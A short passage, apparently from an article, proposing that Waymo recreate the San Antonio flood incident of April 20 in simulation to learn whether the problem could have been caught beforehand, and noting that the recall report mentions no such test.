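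A safer test would be to recreate the San Antonio drive in the simulator, using the software the car had on April 20. If the simulated car also drove into the water, Waymo could have found the problem in simulation beforehand, and either had not run that test or had not acted on the result. If the simulated car stopped, the simulator must differ from the real road in some way that matters for floods. Waymo's World Model can build a simulation from recorded video, but the recall report does not mention any such test.
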